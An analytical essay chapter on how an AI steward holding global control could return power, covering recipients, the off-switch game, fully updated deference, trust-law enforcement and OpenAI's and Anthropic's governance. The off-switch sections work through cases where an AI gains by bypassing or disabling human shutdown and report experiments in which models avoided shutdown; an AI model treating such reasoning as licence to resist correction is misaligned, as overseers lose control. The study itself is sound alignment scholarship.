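
When an occupying army goes home, the inhabitants can see it leave, and someone else can then govern the territory. An AI steward has no home territory to withdraw to, and deleting it would not erase the knowledge needed to build another. The engineers at the company in the opening scene, for example, would still know how to build one.

The company could leave in several ways, all of them incomplete. It could give up the ministries' passwords and keep the system, but it might then retake the networks at any time. It could give the system to someone else, but software is easy to copy, and outsiders would have to check that the company had kept no copy and left no hidden way in. Or it could destroy the system, which might leave everyone defenceless against the next attack. In practice it would probably combine these approaches, returning control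 of hospitals and grids country by country, and either transferring the worldwide capability to a new holder or destroying it under supervision.

If the steward is itself an AI system, leaving would mean starting to obey somebody, or letting somebody switch it off.

### Governments, a world body and everyone alive

Existing governments are the easiest recipients to identify, and they are usually the right ones for the authority a steward took from them. It is harder to decide who should receive the worldwide capability. A single government that received it would become the next steward. If every government received it, some would be at war with each other, and others would use it to repress their own people.

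Even a democracy might be a risky recipient. Forethought describes how AI could help a leader take over a state from inside. Developers might make systems loyal to a person instead of an office, build in loyalties that nobody can detect, or give a small group sole access to the strongest tools for strategy and cyberwarfare. Forethought suggests buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it. A steward could insist on such safeguards before it left, but the United States also presented the Platt Amendment as a safeguard, and it gave the United States a right to intervene in Cuba after the occupation ended.

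Control could pass to a new world body, whose authority would at least extend as far as the steward's power. Jon Truby, a legal scholar in Singapore, has asked who could legitimately speak for humanity if a superintelligent system escaped control. According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he wants a framework backed by the United Nations, with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with the system. That plan is for an emergency, and a body able to negotiate for humanity would still be far from able to govern it. If states waited until a steward already held decisive power, they would be drafting the new body's charter under the watch of the steward it was meant to replace. They would also have to choose a voting rule. Unanimity would let any member block the handover, much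 as France blocked the central German departments in 1945, while under majority voting the losing side would have nowhere outside the body's authority to go.

A vote of everyone alive has a better claim to legitimacy, but voters cannot run a power grid themselves and can only choose among institutions that somebody has put on the ballot. A single vote could also settle too much. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future would not realistically work. He also thinks it would be a tragedy for any one generation to lock in its morals permanently, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done so.

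Future generations have more at stake than anyone but cannot vote. A court can appoint someone to represent the unborn beneficiaries of a family trust, and Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies but cannot overrule them. Living people choose these representatives, and future people cannot dismiss one who does the job badly. Such representatives seem better suited to objecting to irreversible decisions than to receiving control.

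### Who the people are

In 1956 the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings (not the Robert Jennings who wrote about occupied Germany) discussed the idea that the people of a colony should decide its future. He wrote that it sounded reasonable but was ridiculous, because the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote cannot solve it, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote.

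The United Nations planned a referendum in Western Sahara for 1992 but has never held it, largely because Morocco and the independence movement, the Polisario Front, could not agree on who was entitled to vote. Each side knew that the list of voters would more or less decide the result.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision might affect should have a say in it. A rule that includes only the people a decision actually affects cannot identify the voters in advance, because who is affected depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who votes. For most purposes, Goodin's rule gives nearly everybody in the world a say in nearly everything, and many readers have rejected it for that reason. The rule is much less absurd for a steward whose system reaches every country's hospitals and banks.

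Goodin's answer doesn't settle how votes would be counted. One vote per person would give India and China together more than a third of the votes, while one vote per country would give Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, as much say as India. His principle also seems to include people not yet born and any AI systems that have interests of their own.

### A steward that picks or persuades its successor

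A steward with a free choice of recipient can choose one that will do as it says. The company in the scene might set up a foundation, appoint the trustees, transfer the system and announce that it had given up power. It could do this in good faith, since anyone in its position would look for a responsible and competent recipient, and people tend to see those who agree with them that way. In 1946 South Africa reported that the people of South West Africa approved of annexation, but South Africa had chosen whom to consult and how.

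Persuasion is harder to detect. Suppose the company agrees to hand control to an international committee, which relies on the company's system for its briefings. Whenever the committee objects, the system argues that the objection is mistaken, and the members change their minds. After a year the committee is formally in charge and has approved everything. An outsider reading the minutes could not tell whether the system had been right each time or merely persuasive.

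A well-informed steward should be allowed to give advice, but the committee has no other source of advice, so it cannot find out when the steward is wrong. Forethought suggests giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers so that they can protect their share of power in a democracy. In a handover, those advisers would have to come from someone other than the steward. The rules for choosing a recipient should also be settled before anyone can predict whom they will favour. A steward could publish the result it prefers before any vote. If it then gave up control to the side it had opposed, that would be good evidence of a real handover.

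### Handing control to AI systems

Some people would like the recipient to be an AI. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. He wants these systems to think hard about ethics and change their minds for good reasons, and he finds a future run permanently on today's human values nearly as frightening as one run on the values of ancient Egypt. Adelstein wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, but it gives his own view.

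He expects AI to become better than people at governing, for three reasons. Developers can aim for virtue when they build a system, while human evolution was not directed at it. A superintelligent system would know more and reason better. During very rapid technological change, some decisions might have to come faster than any human could make them.

He thinks keeping people in charge with AI advisers would not be enough, because people would ignore the advice when it mattered most. Few people who conclude that eating meat is wrong stop eating it, and he doubts that voters would do much about the suffering of wild animals or digital minds even if an AI told them to. He guesses that a future with nobody steering it towards what is good would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories. His argument relies heavily on that guess.

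Adelstein argues that before handing over most critical decisions to AI systems, people should have strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming. The systems should also have stable preferences, a willingness to keep revising their values, and a good record on smaller decisions such as running a company. They should be better at philosophy than the best humans, which professional philosophers could help judge. To stop one company from building an AI that serves itself, he suggests an international project, or a rule that the leading models from rival companies must agree on a plan.

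Philosophical skill will be the hardest condition to check. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and his host, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people could recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than they were, and Moorhouse doubted that having AI systems evaluate one another would work well enough. In another Forethought interview, the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed whether the wisdom of frontier systems would lag dangerously behind their ability in coding and mathematics. Adelstein answers one version of the worry by saying that an AI able to find moral truths could also tell us whether there are any, but we would need to know that it was good at philosophy before we could believe it.

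He also responds to the charge that a handoff would take away people's right to govern themselves. He argues that most future beings will probably be digital, so keeping power in human hands would exclude far more of them than it included. A handoff could be done simply by giving digital minds political rights and letting their numbers grow. People could keep the solar system, and the AI systems would decide what happens to the rest of the universe.

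Jennings's problem arises here too, and it is harder because the steward can create voters. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, whoever controlled the computers could win an election by running more copies. Digital minds may still have rights, since a mind that can suffer has a claim on others however it came into existence. But nobody who can create voters at will should be allowed to decide how many of them count.

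### Whether people could take control back

Moorhouse and Adelstein also discussed whether people should be able to reverse a handoff or should "tie ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. The case for binding ourselves is that people would be most tempted to take back control when the AI systems had reached a correct but unwelcome conclusion.

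In the essay, Adelstein says that leaving power with humans carries a similar risk, because they too have locked in harmful institutions for long periods. He nonetheless wants an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. This is in slight tension with his argument against a human veto, because a beginner who would only make Magnus Carlsen's chess worse by vetoing his moves would do no better at deciding when to replace him.

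The two can be reconciled if the process for taking back control is slow and demanding. People would then be unable to interfere with each decision, but could still remove a system that had gone badly wrong. It is hard to see a good case for giving up that power while nobody can reliably test the systems' motives and judgment, since a late handoff does some harm but a mistaken one that nobody can undo may be catastrophic. Adelstein would answer that human rulers can make permanent mistakes during the delay. That is true, so the choice depends on how quickly the tests improve.

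Any such legal process also depends on the AI systems' cooperation. If a convention votes to take back control from a system stronger than everyone present, the transfer will happen only if the system allows it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth some amount, U, to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether U is positive or negative. It can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

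A rational human who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value to the human when every harmful case becomes a zero. (E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by the robot's beliefs.) Without asking, the best the robot can do is max(E[U], 0): it acts if the action looks good on average and otherwise switches itself off. The gain from deferring is the difference:

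E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose an AI steward wants to merge thirty countries' hospital records. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the merger is worth +10 to people and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to people has an expected value of 6, which is 4 higher, because they will stop the merger if it is bad.

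People also make mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game to two possible preferences and a fixed chance that the human acts irrationally, which makes the effect of mistakes easy to calculate. The table uses the same stakes of +10 and −10.

| AI's confidence that the merger is good | How often people choose wrongly | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
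|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 5% of the time | 2 | 5.5 |
| 99% | Never | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% of the time | 9.8 | 9.4 |

In the last row, the AI does better by ignoring people, even though its only goal is their good. When the stakes are equal, the AI should defer as long as it is more likely to be wrong than they are. Here its chance of being wrong is 1% and theirs is 5%.

Unequal stakes change the result. If a bad merger would lose 1,000 instead of 10, acting at 99% confidence is worth slightly less than nothing, and deferring is worth about 8.9. The steward would have good reason to consult people before any action that could be catastrophic, but that reason weakens as its confidence grows, and at 99.99% it would act alone again.

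Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and still found that a robot stops deferring to people once it is confident enough. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They also warned designers against making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Such a robot would accept correction more readily but be less useful, and it would lose more usefulness the more options it had.

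An AI steward would probably also know far more than its overseers. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a person and an AI who each see only part of the situation. In one example, the person wants the AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code suits. Matching code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system and scores −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system and scores −1. If the AI always asks before running its code, the person's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, which gives an average score of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Both players are rational and want the same thing, yet they do best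 when the AI sometimes bypasses the off switch.

Garber and colleagues proved that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. They also found that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely decide alone, but no assembly could absorb everything a steward of the world's networks observes.

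### An AI that thinks it has learned enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their result is limited because the robot in their game can learn what people want only by seeing whether they press the switch. A robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, find out what people want, and then decide for itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this into a general objection called fully updated deference. An AI that is uncertain about human values has a reason to defer only while people know something it does not. But if it can learn their values by watching them, it does better by learning than by deferring, and once it has learned all it can, it has no reason left to defer. An AI that foresees this may resist being switched off today, because it expects to do better if it keeps running.

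Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and open to learning more, but nothing it learned about the colour would make it doubt its goal of making paperclips.

Making the AI believe it can never learn what people want does not help. If it believes people's behaviour is no evidence of their values, it has no reason to treat a press of the switch as evidence either.

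Defenders of the approach reply that the paperclip AI began with the wrong range of possibilities. If the range includes what people really want, the AI will be right, or close to it, by the time it stops deferring, and people will have lost little. This is correct, but it moves the problem to the choice of the starting range, and people want an off switch mainly in case the designers chose badly. Some defenders also make a weaker claim, that uncertainty provides time in which research on human values might keep pace with AI. That version suits a temporary steward reasonably well, as long as the handover comes before the steward becomes too certain about what people want.

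Work since 2025 has mostly narrowed the conditions or looked for other designs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are not fully rational, an AI must be uncertain about human values to leave its off switch alone. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the original result assumes that the AI is already trying to serve a human's interests, which is an unsolved problem. The paper offers a method for making an AI with any goal accept changes to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates shutdown orders from the rest of what people tell the AI, so that their wishes about the task and the switch do not affect each other. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to build an AI with no preference between running for a shorter or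 a longer time, which would need no uncertainty about human values.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the danger of AI resisting shutdown is as well established as many writers assume. He argues that although self-preservation helps with most goals, an AI might have several, including respect for people's wishes, and a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. He also examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad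 is right that one experiment with nothing serious at stake is weak evidence about catastrophe, but a steward's overseers would still want better evidence than a lack of proof that it would resist shutdown.

The whole debate leaves out consent, because the game treats people's decisions only as information. On that view, a steward that could predict an assembly's vote perfectly would have no reason to hold the vote. Yet a surgeon needs a patient's consent even if she could have guessed the answer. The game could count acting without consent as a loss. If people lose 1 point whenever the AI acts without asking, acting in the last row of the table is worth 8.8, and deferring, at 9.4, is again the better choice. But the AI would still be the one weighing that loss, and a big enough benefit would outweigh it, so consent protects people only if the steward treats it as a rule.

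### A date, a trigger and a procedure

A steward could name a process instead of a recipient. Soares comes close to proposing this. He thinks a small group may have to use advanced AI to prevent a catastrophe, because no competent worldwide collaboration exists to do it. He considers it morally imperative that this group not decide how the future goes. In his view, it should end the immediate danger, make no lasting decisions while under time pressure, and then pass the question back to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth.

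Soares is fairly optimistic that the group would do this. He argues that anyone able to solve the technical problem would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that the serious researchers he knows are already trying not to leave their fingerprints on the future. This is the weakest part of his case because it relies on the good character of whoever ends up in control, who may be a chief executive or a general rather than one of those researchers. It also leaves the steward to judge when the danger is over and which process is healthy.

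In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to describe where such a process should lead. He uses the title word for a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, without having settled in advance which one. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know which way to go. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal that later generations usually find appalling, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no way to prioritise when many arrive at once. His provisional list of its features includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and debate in which better arguments win over time.

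Viatopia would give a steward something to aim for without deciding the future for everyone, but it is much less useful as a condition for leaving. Outsiders might be able to measure catastrophic risk, but a steward could claim for decades that better arguments were not yet winning. MacAskill's list also contains a tension, because he wants to keep many futures possible while making the arrangements hard to overturn. Keeping many futures possible also means allowing for bad ones, including cruelty that some people would rule out forever.

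Namibia shows that a handover can work without a named recipient. The UN plan left the choice to an election, although the General Assembly had already recognised SWAPO as the people's representative. A steward could set similar terms in advance, with the handover timed by a date or a trigger. Anyone can check a date, but it might force the steward to leave in the middle of an attack. A trigger can follow events, provided that outsiders can measure it. Forethought suggests, for example, that limits on claiming resources in space could take effect once the space economy reached 1% of the Earth's.

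The company in the scene might promise that its powers will end after two years, or sooner if national cybersecurity agencies report six months without a serious breach. Each country's networks would return to the authority its law names. A caretaker with no power to make permanent changes would hold the worldwide capability for one year while an assembly decided whether to share it, keep it under guard or destroy it. The company would have to publish the rules for choosing the assembly on the day it took control, before it could know whom they would favour.

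Somebody still has to write those rules, so a procedure does not solve Jennings's problem. It does make mistakes easier to correct, because an assembly that left people out can admit them later, whereas a named recipient has little reason to. The hardest clause to write covers what happens if the assembly never meets or cannot agree. If the company stays in charge until the assembly agrees, the company gains from every delay. If the company's access ends on the set date regardless, it has a reason to make the assembly work, but everyone else has to accept the risk of another attack when nobody can stop it.

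## Who can enforce a steward's promises while others are still stronger

The company in the opening scene could have promised to limit its power before the attack, when it was one software firm among many and any government could fine it, search its offices or close it. Every AI company is still in that position, so governments could enforce its promises. But enforcement also requires someone who has the right to complain and is willing to use it, and people under occupation have seldom had anyone like that.

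### The outside enforcers of occupation law

A protecting power is a neutral state that looks after one warring side's people who are under the other side's control. Switzerland did this for 35 states during the Second World War. The Fourth Geneva Convention relies on protecting powers to scrutinize how warring parties apply it, and allows them to receive complaints from inhabitants and send delegates to visit detainees. Yet by the Red Cross's count, states have used protecting powers in only five conflicts since 1949: Suez in 1956, Bizerte and Goa in 1961, India and Pakistan in 1971, and the Falklands in 1982. No protecting power oversaw a long occupation in any of these conflicts.

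Both sides have to accept the neutral state that monitors an occupation, so an occupant can escape scrutiny by withholding its consent. In November 1939 Germany told Sweden, which was looking after Polish interests, that its task had ended because Poland no longer existed. The drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions tried to close this gap by letting a body such as the Red Cross act as a substitute. But the substitute also needs the occupant to grant it access, and Israel stopped the Red Cross's visits to Palestinian detainees in October 2023.

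All states have undertaken, under Article 1 of each Geneva Convention, "to respect and to ensure respect" for it. In its 2004 opinion on the wall in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice took this to mean that every party had to ensure Israel's compliance. The United States does not accept that the article gives states duties in wars they are not part of. The parties have held three conferences on the occupied Palestinian territory. The first, in 1999, adjourned the day it opened, and those in 2001 and 2014 produced declarations. Switzerland called a fourth for March 2025 but cancelled it because governments could not agree on a text.

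National courts have occasionally achieved more. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel because of the risk that Israel would use them in serious violations in Gaza. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court left the decision to the minister but ordered him to reconsider the export licence. The campaigners could hold the Dutch government to account in court, but not the Israeli army.

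States use non-recognition more readily, probably because it requires little of them. The United States refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states for half a century. Only Australia formally recognised Indonesia's annexation of East Timor, and Indonesia stayed for 24 years. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to reject any change in Crimea's status, and Russia kept Crimea. Iraq did leave Kuwait within seven months of annexing it, but a coalition army drove it out.

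Non-recognition seldom removes an occupant, but it keeps other people's claims alive. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could present themselves in 1991 as restored states rather than new ones, much as the Dutch state could still claim its bonds in New York. Non-recognition denies the occupant things that depend on other people's acceptance, such as title to land or a valid sale. A company's power to switch off a country's grid does not depend on that acceptance.

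Reciprocity, the fear that the enemy will retaliate in kind, has protected prisoners of war better than civilians under occupation. About 4% of British and American prisoners died in German captivity, compared with more than half of Soviet prisoners. Germany's racial aims in the east explain much of that gap, and reciprocity cannot explain all of it, because the Soviet Union also held German prisoners. An occupied state usually holds none of the occupant's territory, so it has little to threaten the occupant with. The Fourth Geneva Convention also forbids reprisals against the people it protects. An AI steward with no rival would have even less reason to fear retaliation.

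Most occupants brought to trial had already lost. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Reichskommissar whose ordinance had taken the four Dutch bonds, and the Allies hanged him in October 1946. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. Mongolia, a member of the court, had a duty to arrest him when he visited in September 2024, but it let him go home. After the court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

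Most of these enforcers failed because they were unwilling to act or could not get in. Ethiopia and Liberia took South Africa to court over South West Africa, but in 1966 the judges held that they had no right to sue over how it treated the inhabitants. Trust lawyers have dealt with the problem of who has the right to sue for more than two centuries.

### Why a trust needs someone who can sue

Ann Cracherode left her estate to the Bishop of Durham to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he approved. Her relatives challenged the will in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). The bishop wanted nothing for himself and nobody accused him of dishonesty, but the judge, Sir William Grant, still held that the trust failed. Benevolence and liberality could cover almost anything, so a court could not tell whether the bishop had done his duty, and no particular person could demand that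 he do it. "There must be somebody," Grant wrote, "in whose favour the Court can decree performance." He added that a power to spend that no court could control "would be ownership, and not trust". The estate went to the relatives, and the Lord Chancellor upheld the decision in 1805.

A chief executive who promises to hold power "for everyone" has made a promise at least as vague. On Grant's reasoning, he would own the power, even if he meant to use it kindly. When Cracherode's trust failed, her money could return to her family, but there may be no one to whom an AI steward's worldwide capability could return.

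The American scholar James Barr Ames thought the rule was too strict. He argued in 1892 that if a trustee was willing to carry out the donor's wishes, a court had no good reason to stop him just because it could not have forced him to. Ames had a fair point about wills, since Cracherode's wishes came to nothing even though the bishop would probably have honoured them. His argument is less persuasive for a steward, because the public would then depend entirely on the steward staying willing.

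English judges kept to Grant's rule even for aims that sound admirable. In 1952 a judge struck down a trust connected with the Observer newspaper, whose purposes included good understanding between nations and the independence of the press. No particular person could have sued if the trustees had neglected either purpose.

Charities are the main exception. A charitable trust can serve a purpose, such as education or the relief of poverty, without naming beneficiaries, because the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. If Cracherode had limited the bishop to "charity", her gift would have been valid. American states adopted the same arrangement, which is why a nonprofit corporation can have "all of humanity" as its beneficiary. But the states employ few people to enforce it. In 2016 the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 355 full-time staff in state offices that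 regulate charities, while the country had more than a million charities.

Some places instead let the person who creates a trust appoint an enforcer. Under a 1997 Cayman Islands law, a trust can serve almost any lawful purpose as long as it has an enforcer, and only the enforcer may take the trustees to court. Delaware also permits trusts for non-charitable purposes, and a person named in the trust document can enforce them. These arrangements satisfy Grant's rule in form, but they protect the public only if the enforcer is independent of the people who chose him.

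### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI is the clearest present test of the charitable exception. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. In 2019 it moved its staff and most of its intellectual property into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 it proposed to end that control. Delaware, a state of about a million people, elects its attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she could intervene because she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity".

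Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change its plan. OpenAI agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose, and to leave the nonprofit in charge of it. In late October 2025 both attorneys general said they would not object, in return for commitments that largely overlap:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
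- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend all the company's board meetings. Within a year, one more of the nonprofit's directors must also have no seat on the company's board.

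California's version is a contract. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must give his office at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts to review a proposal and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

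These terms answer Grant's objection well. They name someone who can sue and a court that can hear the case, and they replace a vague mission with several duties that a judge could check, such as giving notice on time. But an attorney general who objected to a change after receiving notice would still need other legal grounds to persuade a judge to stop it. The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, but the nonprofit would still lose its right to approve changes to the company's mission.

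The nonprofit is also meant to supervise a company whose board consists mostly of the nonprofit's own directors. Critics quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) said the agreement had gaps. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. That judgment seems fairer, because the original plan would have removed the nonprofit's control altogether.

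An attorney general also has other people to please. The California agreement opens by mentioning thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state, and OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters there. This doesn't show that Bonta's office was soft on the company. But a patient in Kenya, who is as much a beneficiary of OpenAI's mission as any Californian, has no vote in either state and cannot enforce the agreement.

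### Musk v. OpenAI

Groups that disliked OpenAI's plans could petition the attorneys general but could not easily sue. OpenAI (2025) answered one such petition in a May 2025 letter to Bonta, saying that it complied with its legal obligations and would continue to. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was in a stronger position to sue because he had given it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and others. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust requiring OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that the defendants had breached it.

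Musk's right to sue was in doubt for most of the case. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, indicated she would be inclined to block the restructuring if his donations had created a trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, told the magazine that a donor without a binding contract had no more say over a nonprofit's conversion than a parent has over a grown child's career. That October OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject the claim before trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce.

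Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* traces how California widened the group of people who can enforce a charitable trust. Until 1964 only the attorney general could. That year the state's Supreme Court let trustees of an osteopathic college sue over its future, partly because one public office could not watch every charity. Later, a donor who had endowed a professorship of heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the right to sue the university for not hiring anyone qualified to fill it. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue too, as a donor who said he had attached conditions to his gifts. The general public still could not, since the 1964 court had wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

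Musk's case also showed why courts worry about harassment, since he ran xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, and would have gained if the restructuring had failed. A private enforcer usually needs some such motive, because a case like this is expensive and the ordinary beneficiary has almost nothing to gain from it. Musk did have some evidence. In November 2017 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had written privately, after assuring Musk of the opposite, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". In OpenAI's favour, Musk had himself proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, and had not replied when Altman sent him the draft terms of the for-profit arm in 2018.

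The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims a few days earlier, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Mealey's, *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial*, 2026). After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide on 18 May that he had sued too late. They never got past the first question on their form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The time limit was three years, so Musk lost if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021 (Fortune, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and said substantial evidence supported it (Michigan Public, 2026).

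So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust. On timing, Musk had mainly argued that OpenAI changed by degrees and that he could not have known how far it had gone until 2023. But he had complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured the company. Time limits are useful because memories fade and investors need to know where they stand, but they make it hard to enforce a promise that the other side abandons gradually, since a lawsuit can look premature until the deadline has passed. The officials in the earlier scenario, who delegate their decisions to AI one software contract at a time, would be just as hard to sue in time.

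Musk's appeal had not properly begun by the late summer of 2026. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese law firm's account of the case, explains that the jury was only advisory and that the judge formally adopted its verdict on 20 May. Antitrust claims were still pending in the same lawsuit, so Musk needed her permission to appeal before they were resolved. He asked for it on 19 May, but when that account was written, some time after 10 August, she had not ruled and he had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. The trial that a Texas judge has set for 15 March 2027 concerns a separate antitrust suit. An appeal could raise the unusual use of an advisory jury. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's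 *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) says such a jury's verdicts have "no standing" with a higher court.

California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, and Bonta reserved all his rights in the memorandum. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the two attorneys general "cannot sanitize" what OpenAI had done. He was right that their decision did not settle Musk's claim. But Musk is now out of time, which leaves the attorneys general as the only enforcers recognised as able to reopen the question, and they would have to challenge a structure they had agreed not to oppose.

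### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation and was never a charity. In September 2023 it published an account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust it had created to oversee its board. The trust had five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who served one-year terms and chose their own successors. It held a special class of shares that let it elect some of the directors at first and a majority within four years. Anthropic also had to give the trustees advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company.

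The trustees' power to elect and remove most of the board is strong because they can use it without suing anybody and, unlike a regulator, can replace the people in charge before anything has gone wrong. Their weakness is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust's terms and powers without their consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed, and trustees who appoint their own successors do need some check. But this check is held by investors, whose financial interests the trust exists to balance.

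The public has no such power. The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it has no named beneficiaries and someone else must be able to enforce it. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who worked on the design, wrote in 2023 that the company itself could do so, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its shares for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public, only the company they supervise and those stockholders could sue them. No attorney general represents humanity here as Jennings does for OpenAI, because the trust is not a charity. Anthropic's own charter would not help the public much either, because in Delaware only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or a smaller stake if the company is listed, can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose.

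One reason to keep outsiders from enforcing the trust is that competitors could otherwise tie up every decision in court, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that one probably would try. A named enforcer with no shares in the company, as in the Cayman model, would avoid most of this. Someone independent would have to appoint the enforcer, because otherwise the company would be choosing who holds it to its promises.

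### The promises of 2026

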